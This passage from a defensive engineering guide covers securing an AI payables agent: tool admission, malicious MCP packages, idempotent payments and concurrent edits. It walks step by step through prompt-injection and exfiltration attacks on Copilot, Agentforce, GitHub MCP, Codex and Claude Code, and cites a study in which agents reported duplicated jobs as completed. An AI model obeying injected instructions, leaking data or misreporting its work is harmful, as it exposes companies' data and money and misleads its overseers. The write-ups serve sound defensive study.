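  "version": "1.4.2",
  "tool": "convert",
  "entry_sha256": "9b1c...e07a",       // name, description, schemas, annotations
  "outgoing_hosts": ["rates.example"], // all other traffic is blocked
  "owner": "treasury-it",
  "approved": "2026-11-20"
}
```

The gateway recomputes the hashes whenever it receives a new tool list. If a tool's hash has changed, the gateway removes the tool and alerts the owner, who can compare the old and new text. The gateway should do the same with any advice for the model in the server's `server/discover` reply. Some alerts will be only for spelling corrections, which a reviewer can approve quickly.

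A matching hash does not prove that the program behind the tool is unchanged, and it doesn't cover the results the server returns, which can also contain instructions.

### Malicious packages

An update to the postmark-mcp package, which let agents send email through the Postmark service, made it harmful without needing to change a tool description. Early versions worked as promised, but a later one secretly copied every message to an address outside the user's company. According to CloudSEK, this was the first confirmed malicious MCP server in real use, in September 2025.

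After the update, postmark-mcp would have given agents the same tool and the same successful replies as before. Pinning an earlier version would have kept the harmful code out until someone reviewed it, and comparing the two versions would have shown the added recipient. Network limits would probably not have helped, because the package sent the copies through the email service it was supposed to contact.

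Pinning also delays security fixes, so the manufacturer should review urgent patches within a day or two and leave routine updates for a regular schedule. It should pin the package's dependencies too, because otherwise an update to one of them could bring in new code without changing the package's version number.

### Name collisions

A name collision can do more damage than sending a payment to a test copy of the finance system. The NSA describes systems that look up a missing tool by name in public registries as well as in local software. An attacker who publishes a tool under that name can get the company's system to load and run their code.

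The company can prevent this by disabling automatic lookup. Package names must also match exactly, because attackers publish packages whose names differ from a popular package's name by a letter or a hyphen. Employees should install servers from the internal registry instead of typing a package name from memory.

### How often models obey

The MCPTox benchmark (2025) measured how often tool poisoning works. It tested 20 models on more than 1,300 malicious cases, using 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools. In each case, a poisoned tool description was meant to make the model misuse a legitimate tool, so the poisoned tool itself never had to run. Syed cites the benchmark as evidence that these weaknesses matter outside test environments.

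The attack succeeded in 72.8% of cases against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Not all the other attacks succeeded, since a model can also ignore the instruction or fail to carry it out. More capable models were often more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. These models are now old, so the manufacturer should not use the rates to predict how a current model will behave. It can instead test its own host by adding a poisoned tool that asks for dummy data.

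### Instruction files

An attacker can also bypass the admission procedure by getting an agent to change its own settings. Coding agents read instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, when they start work in a folder. In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells agent-monitoring software, found a malicious instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder after its software stopped a coding agent from installing a harmful package named in the file.

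Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* explains that a website can save a file to Downloads without the user clicking or approving anything. Operating systems block unapproved programs from the internet, but not plain text. If someone later starts an agent in that folder, the agent may treat the file as instructions from the user.

The file was written for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Forever Security found that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, though most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). Codex first changed its settings for the whole computer, so every later session, in any project, would run the attacker's command. The file's length and dull engineering language helped the attack, since Codex refused a short request to install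 the package.

The researchers then wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code. It presented a settings change as setup for the company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's requests, including the user's login token, to a server the attacker controlled. The attack worked about 50% of the time. The two rates can't be used to compare the agents directly, because the attacks required different actions.

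The same method can register a hostile MCP server, as the Windsurf case showed, and the server then starts without review. To prevent this, the manufacturer can keep its agents' settings in files that only administrators can change, and configure its hosts to reject any server missing from the internal registry. It should also stop employees from running agents in the Downloads folder. Forever Security found that about half of its customers had agents running there, so a written rule alone may not be enough.

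## Limiting the harm from instructions hidden in business data

A tool server can pass every admission check and still deliver an attack. The pump manufacturer's email server returns whatever suppliers send, including any instruction to the model a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. Support tickets, customer records and calendar entries carry the same risk of indirect prompt injection, because outsiders write some of their text.

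All of this text reaches the model in the same form as the company's own instructions. The host can label the invoice as outside material, and the model's developer can train the model to give such material less authority, but the model may still follow an instruction in it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak* that software cannot check ordinary language against a fixed format the way it can check a date or an account number.

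### Three conditions for stealing data

An injected instruction can steal data when one agent combines three things: it reads content that outsiders can write, it can reach private data, and it has a way to send data out. Developers often call this the "lethal trifecta", the term that Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, applied to a leak from Salesforce. The payables agent meets all three conditions:

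| Condition | In the payables agent | What the manufacturer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Invoices, supplier emails and the credit firm's explanation | Very little, since reading invoices is the job |
| Private data | Orders, prices and bank details for every supplier | Let each job read only the records of the supplier it concerns |
| A way out | The currency converter, tasks for the credit firm, replies to suppliers, and images in the clerk's chat window | Remove the converter and the images, use standard replies, and send the credit firm only a registration number |

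An image can leak data because a browser requests it from whatever address the model writes. If that address contains a supplier's bank details, whoever runs the server can read them in its log.

Stealing money requires less access than stealing data. An attacker can make the agent record a payment to the wrong account as long as it reads outside content and has permission to write. No data has to leave the company, so blocking outbound data protects the manufacturer's secrets but not its payments.

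### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and company files to answer questions. The employee did not have to open the attacker's email or click on anything. Reddy and Gujral trace the attack:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. They read like a request to the human recipient, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets them through.
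2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions.
3. The model writes confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes external links, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The browser tries to load the image. It may load images only from listed domains, so the address points to a Microsoft Teams preview service on the list. That service fetches the attacker's address, details included.

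The email also told the model not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

An earlier Copilot leak, found in February 2024, worked only if the user clicked a link with the data hidden in it. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon dealt with a similar problem in Q, its assistant for businesses, by no longer displaying links. This completely blocks leaks through clicked links, but employees lose useful links too.

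### Salesforce's public web form

Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, works on a company's customer records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each form submission on a public website into a sales lead, so any visitor to the site can write text that an Agentforce agent will later read.

Noma Security reported the first of two attacks through this form, ForcedLeak, in July 2025. The attacker put instructions in the description field, which had room for about 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). When an employee asked about the lead, the agent also collected the email addresses of other leads and put them in an image address. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted domains, but the registration of one had lapsed. The researchers bought that domain, which was available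 for as little as $5 (The Hacker News, 2025), and received the data. Salesforce recovered the domain and began to block agent output that pointed to any address outside its Trusted URLs list.

A year later, Zenity Labs got past that list with an attack it named SalesBleed, which began with the same form. The check misread some domain endings and character sequences, so the agent could again produce an image address containing customer data (Antipov, 2026, *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*). The data left through a DNS lookup, which finds the network address for a domain name (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). Because the domain name contained the stolen data, the lookup itself disclosed it. The data could already be gone when the agent told the employee that security policy had blocked the content.

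SalesBleed could also leak data through Slack, which fetches every link in a message to build a preview. The agent could reply in Slack threads without confirmation or a clear sign of who had started the message, so an outsider could send phishing messages from inside the company. The malicious lead stayed in the database, and each new question about it could trigger the attack again.

Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs check in August 2026, and Zenity confirmed in September that the whole chain no longer worked. Risky Slack actions now require confirmation by default. According to its *Security Advisories*, Salesforce had already changed the confirmation settings in August 2025 for actions such as cancelling an order, so a company needs to review these settings whenever its agent gains a new action.

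Similar attacks through public forms worked against Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found such flaws in Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, and that both companies patched them.

### Copilot again: SearchLeak and ReLeak

In SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), the instructions came from a link rather than a business record. The security company Varonis found that Copilot's enterprise search page accepted a query in its web address and treated it as a request from the user. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link to Microsoft's site and send it to an employee. One click made Copilot search the employee's mailbox and write an email's title, which might include a login code, into an image address.

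Copilot neutralised images in an answer only after it had finished writing the answer. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, explains that the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before the protection took effect. The request went to Bing, an allowed domain, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published it in June 2026. A defence that treats only emails and documents as untrusted would not have stopped this attack, because the instructions arrived as the user's own query.

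A similar route through Bing still worked later that summer. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more Copilot attacks, all starting with an email the employee need not open. The team, now part of Cato Networks, is the one that found EchoLeak. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, lists the exits and the dates on which Microsoft closed them:

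| Exit | How the data left | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access contacted an outside server | 17 September |
| Generated files | Copilot saved an Office or PDF file containing a link, and Microsoft's background processing followed it | 11 November |
| Bing images | The browser loaded an image through Bing | 15 November |

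Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in tests of the generated files, the data leaked one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. An employee watching the chat window would have seen no sign of it. Each feature that let Copilot run code or create files also gave attackers another way to try to get data out.

### GitHub: one token for public and private code

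In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through the MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The server's code had no flaw, and its tool descriptions were accurate.

1. An attacker posts an issue, or problem report, in a developer's public repository, where anyone may write.
2. The developer asks an agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the hidden instructions and uses the developer's token to read private repositories.
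4. The agent publishes the private information in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository.

The token gave the agent access to every repository the developer could reach, although the job involved only one. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. Invariant Labs also recommended letting an agent work with only one repository per session.

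A filter on outgoing addresses would not have helped, because the agent wrote the data to GitHub with a tool it was allowed to use. The attack also damaged the integrity, or correctness, of records, because the agent posted something in the developer's name that the developer had not requested. With permission to change code, the agent could have added a back door in the same way.

Hidden instructions can also enter through other work trackers. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration in which a Jira ticket made the coding tool Cursor run code and expose passwords or keys from the developer's computer.

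The manufacturer can apply the GitHub lesson by giving each invoice job a token that gives access to only one supplier's records. An instruction hidden in the Harrow Castings invoice could then expose only Harrow's records, most of which Harrow already has.

### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Researchers found all of these flaws and reported them to the companies responsible. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed through EchoLeak, and Cato Networks knew of none harmed through ReLeak. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had exploited SearchLeak before its disclosure. Salesforce declined to tell The Register whether attackers had used ForcedLeak, according to a copy of the Register article at updategamers (2025).

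The lack of known victims is fairly weak evidence of safety, because these attacks can leave few traces at the victim's company. In ShadowLeak, another demonstration, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that it might therefore not appear in the victim company's own monitoring.

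Criminals do plant such instructions. The malicious file that Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder in October 2026 was a real attack on a coding agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also cites research that found injected prompts on public web pages. Neither finding shows how often attacks on business agents succeed, so the best available numbers come from tests.

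### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | Guarantee | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist injection | None, although attacks succeed less often | Wording that the model still obeys |
| Filtering what the model reads | None, although known attacks may fail | Instructions that look like normal business text |
| Separate models for reading and acting | Outside text cannot add a step to the plan | A false value, such as the wrong account number |
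| Tracking where data came from | A tool refuses values from sources that the company's rules forbid | Any combination of source and tool that the rules do not cover |
| Restricting outbound addresses | Data cannot go directly to an unlisted address | Allowed services that pass requests on, and tools that publish data |
| Fixed workflow | Only steps written in the code can run | False values within those steps |

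These guarantees assume that the software enforcing them has no flaws. The SalesBleed attack, for example, bypassed an address list because the code misread some addresses.

Address lists also failed because of overlooked problems with the listed domains. The Teams and Bing services forwarded requests to other sites, and anyone could buy the lapsed Salesforce domain. The manufacturer should therefore keep its list very short, check who owns each domain, and leave out any service that fetches an address on request. It should also apply the list before the browser displays any part of the answer.

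Filters are easy to add and stop careless attacks, but EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks got past Microsoft's filters. A filter's score on a fixed set of attacks can also be misleading. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted their methods to the defence easily bypassed some defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

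### Success rates and the number of attempts

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. Participants could see the agent's conversation, knew exactly which harmful action the agent had to take, and could revise their text after each reply. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

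Every model failed sometimes. The failure rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). Attacks succeeded more often against agents that call business tools (4.8% on average) than against coding agents (2.5%). One attack template, in which the model was told that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

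The rates above exclude attacks that the user might have noticed. With those included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and more resistant models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%. These higher rates are more useful to the manufacturer, because the finance system may pay an invoice overnight before a clerk has read the agent's summary.

Even the lowest rate becomes a problem if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a fraudster sends 500 invoices and each has an independent 0.5% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is

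1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. An attacker need not write 500 invoices by hand, either. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases for ReLeak, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts.

In practice the attempts are not independent, which can make the true probability lower or higher. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so its 0.5% failure rate is an average over scenarios where it never failed and others where it failed more often. Suppose a particular fraudster's methods never work on half of all invoice agents and work 1% of the time on the other half. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts on a randomly chosen agent is about 50%.

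When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A fraudster who finds an invoice that works can therefore send another with a much better chance of success than 0.5%. Fraudsters can also practise in private on the manufacturer's model, if anyone can rent it, or on a different one, since the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The manufacturer might then receive only one malicious invoice, which the fraudster has already tested.

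Newer models do not remove the problem. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a company that sells AI security services, hides attacks in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio:

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
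| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

PromptArmor labels these results "k=5", and every rate corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 210, which suggests that 42 cases each ran five times. If the company counted a case as a success when any one of five attempts worked, the rate per attempt would be lower. Either way, the rates are not comparable with those from the contest, which used other tasks and attacks, so Fable 5.2's 10.0% does not mean it is weaker than Opus 4.5. The large differences within the benchmark still matter when choosing a model, but none of the rates is low enough to let an agent make large payments on the model's judgement alone.

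### Separating reading from acting

CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses one model to plan and another to read outside content. In the payables agent it would work like this:

1. The planning model sees the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, looks up the order and creates the payment.
2. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the invoice.
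3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the order number and the amount.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from. Before it calls the payment tool, it checks the company's rules for that tool.

A hidden instruction can still corrupt the output of the model that reads the data, but it cannot add a call to the currency converter, because the program has already been written. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the injection can only change the value of a variable. That value might be a bank account number, so payments must still go only to the account on file.

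The separation makes some tasks harder, because the planning model has to write the program before anyone knows what the invoice contains. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, who developed CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, compared with 84% without the protection. A company also has to write rules for its own tools. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which compares several defences, left CaMeL out of one benchmark because CaMeL's interpreter and task-specific rules did not fit the common test software.

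The guarantee can also fail when agents delegate work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to each of three agents: one that read a database of job applicants, one that sent messages, and one that directed both. They hid an instruction in the database and asked the agents to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database text never changed the directing agent's plan, but that agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

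The researchers' successor, multi-CaMeL, sends the request and the data separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. They tested it with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

These rates come from a benchmark that did not include the thousands of adaptive attempts participants made in the contest. The gap between 0.2% and 0.0% probably understates the benefit of multi-CaMeL, because an attacker who knows about the weakness can target it, as the researchers did. Multi-CaMeL also made agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

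The manufacturer cannot make the credit firm adopt multi-CaMeL, but it can limit what it accepts from the firm's risk agent. If the manufacturer's software accepts only "low", "medium" or "high" and discards the written explanation, the risk agent can still give a false rating but cannot send an instruction. A clerk who needs the explanation can read it outside the manufacturer's agent.

### A fixed workflow for ordinary invoices

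Most invoices need no plan, because the steps are always the same. The manufacturer can write those steps in ordinary code and use a model only to extract the supplier number, order number, invoice number and amount. The code then checks that the order belongs to that supplier and that the amount matches, and proposes a payment to the account on file. If an instruction hidden in the invoice makes the model extract a different amount, the check fails and the invoice goes to a clerk.

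The drawback is that invoices covering two orders or a partial delivery also go to a clerk, even though a more flexible agent might have handled them. If 30 of the manufacturer's 300 daily invoices fall outside the workflow and each takes four minutes, the clerks spend two hours a day on them. The company can estimate the number of such invoices in advance by running last month's invoices through the code.

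An agent can help with those 30 invoices without being able to pay them. It can read each invoice, compare it with that supplier's orders and suggest how to divide the amount, while a clerk enters the payment. The agent should have no access to other suppliers' records or to outside addresses, and its suggestions should appear as plain text without links or images. A hidden instruction could still produce a bad suggestion, so the clerk should check each suggestion against the original order before entering anything.

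## Writing records once and correctly: retries, duplicates and partial failures

An agent that resists every hidden instruction can still pay a correct invoice twice if the finance server's reply gets lost and the host retries. Without the reply, the host cannot tell whether the server saved the payment, is still processing it, or never received the request.

Under the current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a request is lost if its reply stream breaks, and the client must send the call again as a new request with a new ID. The server therefore cannot recognise a retry by its ID. If request 41 was a payment, for example, request 42 could be a retry of it or a separate payment. The server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation, but MCP only recommends that it stop work "as soon as practical", and by then it may have saved the payment.

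The NSA warned in May 2026 that MCP does not enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it. The July revision did not add an idempotency requirement.

Consider a larger company whose agents make 10,000 payment writes a day. If the network loses 0.4% of replies, 40 writes have an unknown outcome. If the server had already saved half of those, a host that always retries creates

10,000 × 0.004 × 0.5 = 20

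duplicate payments a day. A host that never retries leaves 20 payments unmade instead. At the pump manufacturer, with 300 invoices a day, blind retries would create about three duplicates in a five-day week.

### Why checking first is not enough

The obvious remedy is to look up the payment and retry only if it is missing. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents do this. Nine models billed customers, sent emails and opened tickets in six simulated services while the test software injected faults. A hidden ledger recorded every write that took effect in 25,930 runs. For the six strongest models, all told to perform each action exactly once, the results depended on the fault:

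| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service saved the write, but the reply never arrived | 0.5% |
| The service saved the write but reported an error | 8% |
| The first request was still in progress when the caller gave up | 56% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% |

An agent that checks for an existing record before retrying avoids a duplicate only if the first write is already visible. If the first request is still in progress, the agent finds no record and sends a second request. Checking also doesn't help when the network delivers a request twice, because the agent receives a normal reply and has no reason to check.

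Li proves that when a request may still be in progress and processing time has no known limit, no lookup strategy can guarantee that the job is done exactly once. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when its first request has failed. It must then send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request is still being processed and won't show up in lookups for an hour, every lookup in the first ten minutes returns the same result as if it had failed, so the agent sends the second request and both take effect.

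Waiting before checking helps if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% of runs were right even with an hour's wait. With idempotency keys, which software added where the model left them out, 94% of runs were right and the average run took a minute and a half.

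A lookup tool can lead to more duplicate writes. The strongest models duplicated 13% of writes that had no lookup tool, compared with 28% to 31% of repeatable writes that had one. They usually asked a person when they had no lookup tool, but trusted an out-of-date answer when they had one.

Some network libraries retry failed calls automatically, before the failure reaches the model or the host's own code. Adding such retries in Li's tests cut the share of correct runs from 72% to 50%, so the manufacturer should switch them off for any write that has no key. It also cannot rely on the agent to report a duplicate, since agents reported the job as completed in 90% of the runs where they had created a duplicate.

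### One key for each payment

An idempotency key makes the retry safe whatever happened to the first attempt. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, compare the possible responses to a timeout. Applied to a payment, their comparison gives the number of payments that end up in the finance system:

| Response | First attempt failed | First attempt still running | First attempt saved but not yet visible |
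|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the Harrow invoice, the process works like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the host builds a key from the business event, such as "pay/S-2208/HC-1193/1" for the first instalment of Harrow's invoice HC-1193. It saves the key with the job, so that a restart does not lose it.
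2. The host sends the key as an ordinary tool argument, because MCP has no standard field for it.
3. The finance server starts a database transaction, a group of changes that the database saves together or not at all. It inserts the key into a table that allows each key only once.
4. In the same transaction, the server saves the payment and stores its reply beside the key.
5. If the key already exists, the server creates nothing and returns the stored reply.

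In a database, steps 3 and 4 might look like this:

```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO request_keys (caller, key, request_hash)
  VALUES ('payables-agent', 'pay/S-2208/HC-1193/1', '5c2e...');
INSERT INTO payments (supplier_id, invoice_no, amount_cents)
  VALUES ('S-2208', 'HC-1193', 4820000);
UPDATE request_keys SET reply = '{"payment_id":"P-90114"}'
  WHERE caller = 'payables-agent' AND key = 'pay/S-2208/HC-1193/1';
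COMMIT;                                -- key, payment and reply become permanent together
```

Saving the payment and the key in a single transaction protects against a crash halfway through. If the server saved the payment first and crashed before saving the key, a retry would pay again. If it saved the key first and crashed before saving the payment, it would find the key on the retry and create no payment. Munjal makes the same point in a talk at MCP Dev Summit India 2026, and adds that the server has to enforce the key, because sending one to a server that ignores it has no effect.

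The server uses the request hash to catch a different mistake, the reuse of a key for a changed request. If a second request arrives with the same key but an amount of $4,820, the server should reject it, because returning the stored reply would suggest that it had accepted the new amount.

Servers often delete old keys. In the scenario Liu and colleagues tested, keys were guaranteed to be kept for 24 hours, so a retry two days later would have had no protection. For invoices, the manufacturer should also have a permanent database rule against paying the same instalment of the same supplier's invoice twice. This rule would catch an invoice that a supplier emails again three weeks later, whereas a new random key for each job would not.

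When Li let every write accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The models attached keys in 98% of runs with faults, without extra instruction.

### Why the host should set the key

The remaining duplicates came from how models handled the keys. When the first request was slow and the agent retried it with the original key, none of the 432 retries created a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries created a duplicate. Twice the model made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries created a duplicate.

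Even when the key is computed from the request, a retry can produce a different key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key made by hashing the agent's identity, the action, the content and a time period. If the model writes "Castings, order 7731" in the payment note the first time and "Steel castings for PO 7731" the second time, the hash changes and the server processes the retry as a new payment. The hash can also change if the retry falls in the next time period.

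A model may also pick the wrong key from its input. Liu and colleagues showed three OpenAI models a timeout, the original key and a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The other two models reused the original key every time. The study covered only four software tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off, so the rates may not carry over to payments. Still, an old key in a log could plausibly confuse a model in the same way.

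The host can prevent these errors by removing the key argument from the tool description the model sees and adding the key after the model makes the call. All payment calls for one instalment of an invoice then carry the same key, however the model words them.

The key still depends on the invoice number the model extracted. If the model extracts HC-1193 on the first attempt and HC-1198 on the second, the keys differ, so the host should save the extracted values before the first attempt and reuse them. The finance system can also hold any payment that matches a recent one in supplier and amount until a clerk has compared the two invoices.

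### When one system saves and another does not

A payment to Harrow may involve three systems. The finance system records the payment, the general ledger (the company's main accounts) records the expense, and the email system sends the supplier the expected payment date. No single database transaction covers all three. If the ledger goes offline after the finance system records the payment, the company will make a payment that its accounts do not show.

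Completing a partly finished operation is usually best. When the finance system saves the payment, it can use the same transaction to save a note that a ledger entry is due. A separate program then keeps sending the entry, with its own idempotency key, until the ledger confirms it. Programmers call the list of these unsent entries an outbox.

Sometimes the ledger refuses the entry for good, for instance because the accounting period has closed. The company then needs a compensating action, a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces this approach to the saga pattern, which divides a long job into separate transactions and pairs each with a planned reversal. The paper also warns that some effects have no reversal:

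| Action | How the manufacturer can reverse it |
|---|---|
| Schedule a payment | Cancel it before the nightly payment run |
| Post a ledger entry | Post an opposite entry, leaving both in the accounts |
| Send a bank transfer | Ask the supplier to return the money |
| Email the supplier | Send a correction, since nobody can recall the first message |

*Atomix* (2026) points out that compensation comes too late to stop an email, so software has to identify permanent actions before running them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools into those that only calculate, those that read, those whose changes someone can correct later, and those whose changes are final. With these labels, the host can delay the email until the payment and the ledger entry have both succeeded.

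*Cordon* (2026) applies this to a whole job by holding back all outside effects until software has checked the complete set of changes. This suits an email or a payment proposal, but it doesn't work when the agent needs the real result of one outside action to choose the next.

The manufacturer's programmers should choose in advance the operation that reverses each tool's action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find this compensating operation, because the model may invent one. The reply to a cancellation can also be lost, so the cancellation needs an idempotency key.

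Batches can fail partway within a single system. If an agent submits 40 payments and the server saves 20 before the connection drops, resending the whole batch pays the first 20 suppliers twice. A separate key for each payment lets the server skip the ones it has already saved.

### Two agents editing one record

Suppose the payables agent and a purchasing agent both read Harrow's supplier record at 10:00. The purchasing agent changes the payment terms from 30 days to 60. The payables agent then corrects the postal address in the copy it read earlier and saves the whole record. Both edits were valid, but the second save changed the terms back to 30 days. *S-Bus* (2026) describes this kind of silent overwrite and notes that three common frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no rules on which agent may change shared text.

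The usual protection is a version number that goes up with every save. The database accepts a change only if the record still has the version that the agent read:

```
UPDATE suppliers
SET postal_address = '14 Mill Lane', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'S-2208' AND version = 17;  -- changes nothing if someone else saved first
```

If the update changes nothing, the agent has to read the record again before deciding what to do.

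The host should save the version number when an agent reads a record, instead of relying on the model to repeat it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested 3,456 proposed changes from three small models while another program altered the same records. When the check used the version number the model wrote in its proposal, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions. None got through when the check used the number the host had saved at the time of the read. The errors came mainly from one model, Phi-4-mini, which often wrote a different number from the one it was shown. If it read version 17 but wrote 18, and another program then saved version 18, the check passed even though the agent had never read that version.

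Version checks also block safe writes. In scripted tests on a PostgreSQL database, they stopped 80% of writes that were still safe, for example after someone had only updated an audit field. Zheng and colleagues compared them with checks on specific conditions, which for a payment might be that the supplier is still active and the invoice is still unpaid. The condition checks blocked no safe writes, but they missed all five hazards the researchers deliberately left out of the conditions. The manufacturer could use condition checks for invoices, where its staff know what makes a payment valid, and version checks for bank details, where any unexpected change should be reviewed.

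Neither check catches a problem in a record that the agent read but did not change, unless the check also covers that record. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this on a live group of servers. One agent listed the services running a faulty software version and began to repair them. Before it reached one service, a second agent read the faulty version there and created a test copy from it. The first agent had made its list before the copy existed, so it left the copy unrepaired, and both agents reported success.

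Running the agents one at a time would have prevented this, as would locks, which stop other agents from using a record until one has finished with it. Researchers disagree about locks because agents are slow. In ten workloads where agents competed for the same data, Lyu and colleagues found that holding locks for the whole task left agents stuck waiting for one another 0.81 times per trial and saved almost no time. Without any coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Their system tells an agent about a conflicting change and lets it redo the affected steps. This came within 5% of the correctness of running agents in turn and was 1.4 times as fast. However, it relies on the model to judge which changes matter.

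*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) instead recommends locking before the read when repeating the model's work would be expensive. In its approach, an agent that cannot get a lock gives up the operation immediately rather than wait while holding other locks. The manufacturer can avoid most of the problem with a queue that handles each supplier's jobs one at a time. The queue can still process invoices from different suppliers in parallel, and a wait of a few minutes rarely matters for a payment due in 30 days.

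### A valid record can still be wrong

Keys and version checks ensure that the agent writes a record once and from current data, but not that the record is correct. A schema check confirms that the supplier number is text and the amount is a whole number, so it doesn't catch an agent entering supplier S-2280 instead of S-2208. If the tool expects cents and the agent enters 48200 for a $48,200 invoice, the amount also passes the check, and the tool records a payment of $482.

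Before saving a payment, the finance server should repeat the fixed workflow's check that the order belongs to the supplier. It should also check two other conditions against its own records:

- The payment, added to earlier ones, does not exceed the value of the goods received on that order. This catches a second full payment after a partial delivery.
- The currency matches the order, and the due date follows the supplier's agreed terms.

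If these checks run in the host, another program that calls the server directly can skip them. They also would not catch a payment against the wrong order if Harrow had two open orders for the same amount. When the invoice does not clearly identify the order, a clerk has to choose.

After saving a payment, the host should read it back and compare it with what it sent. A server might ignore an argument it does not recognise, such as a due date under an old field name, and still return a success message.

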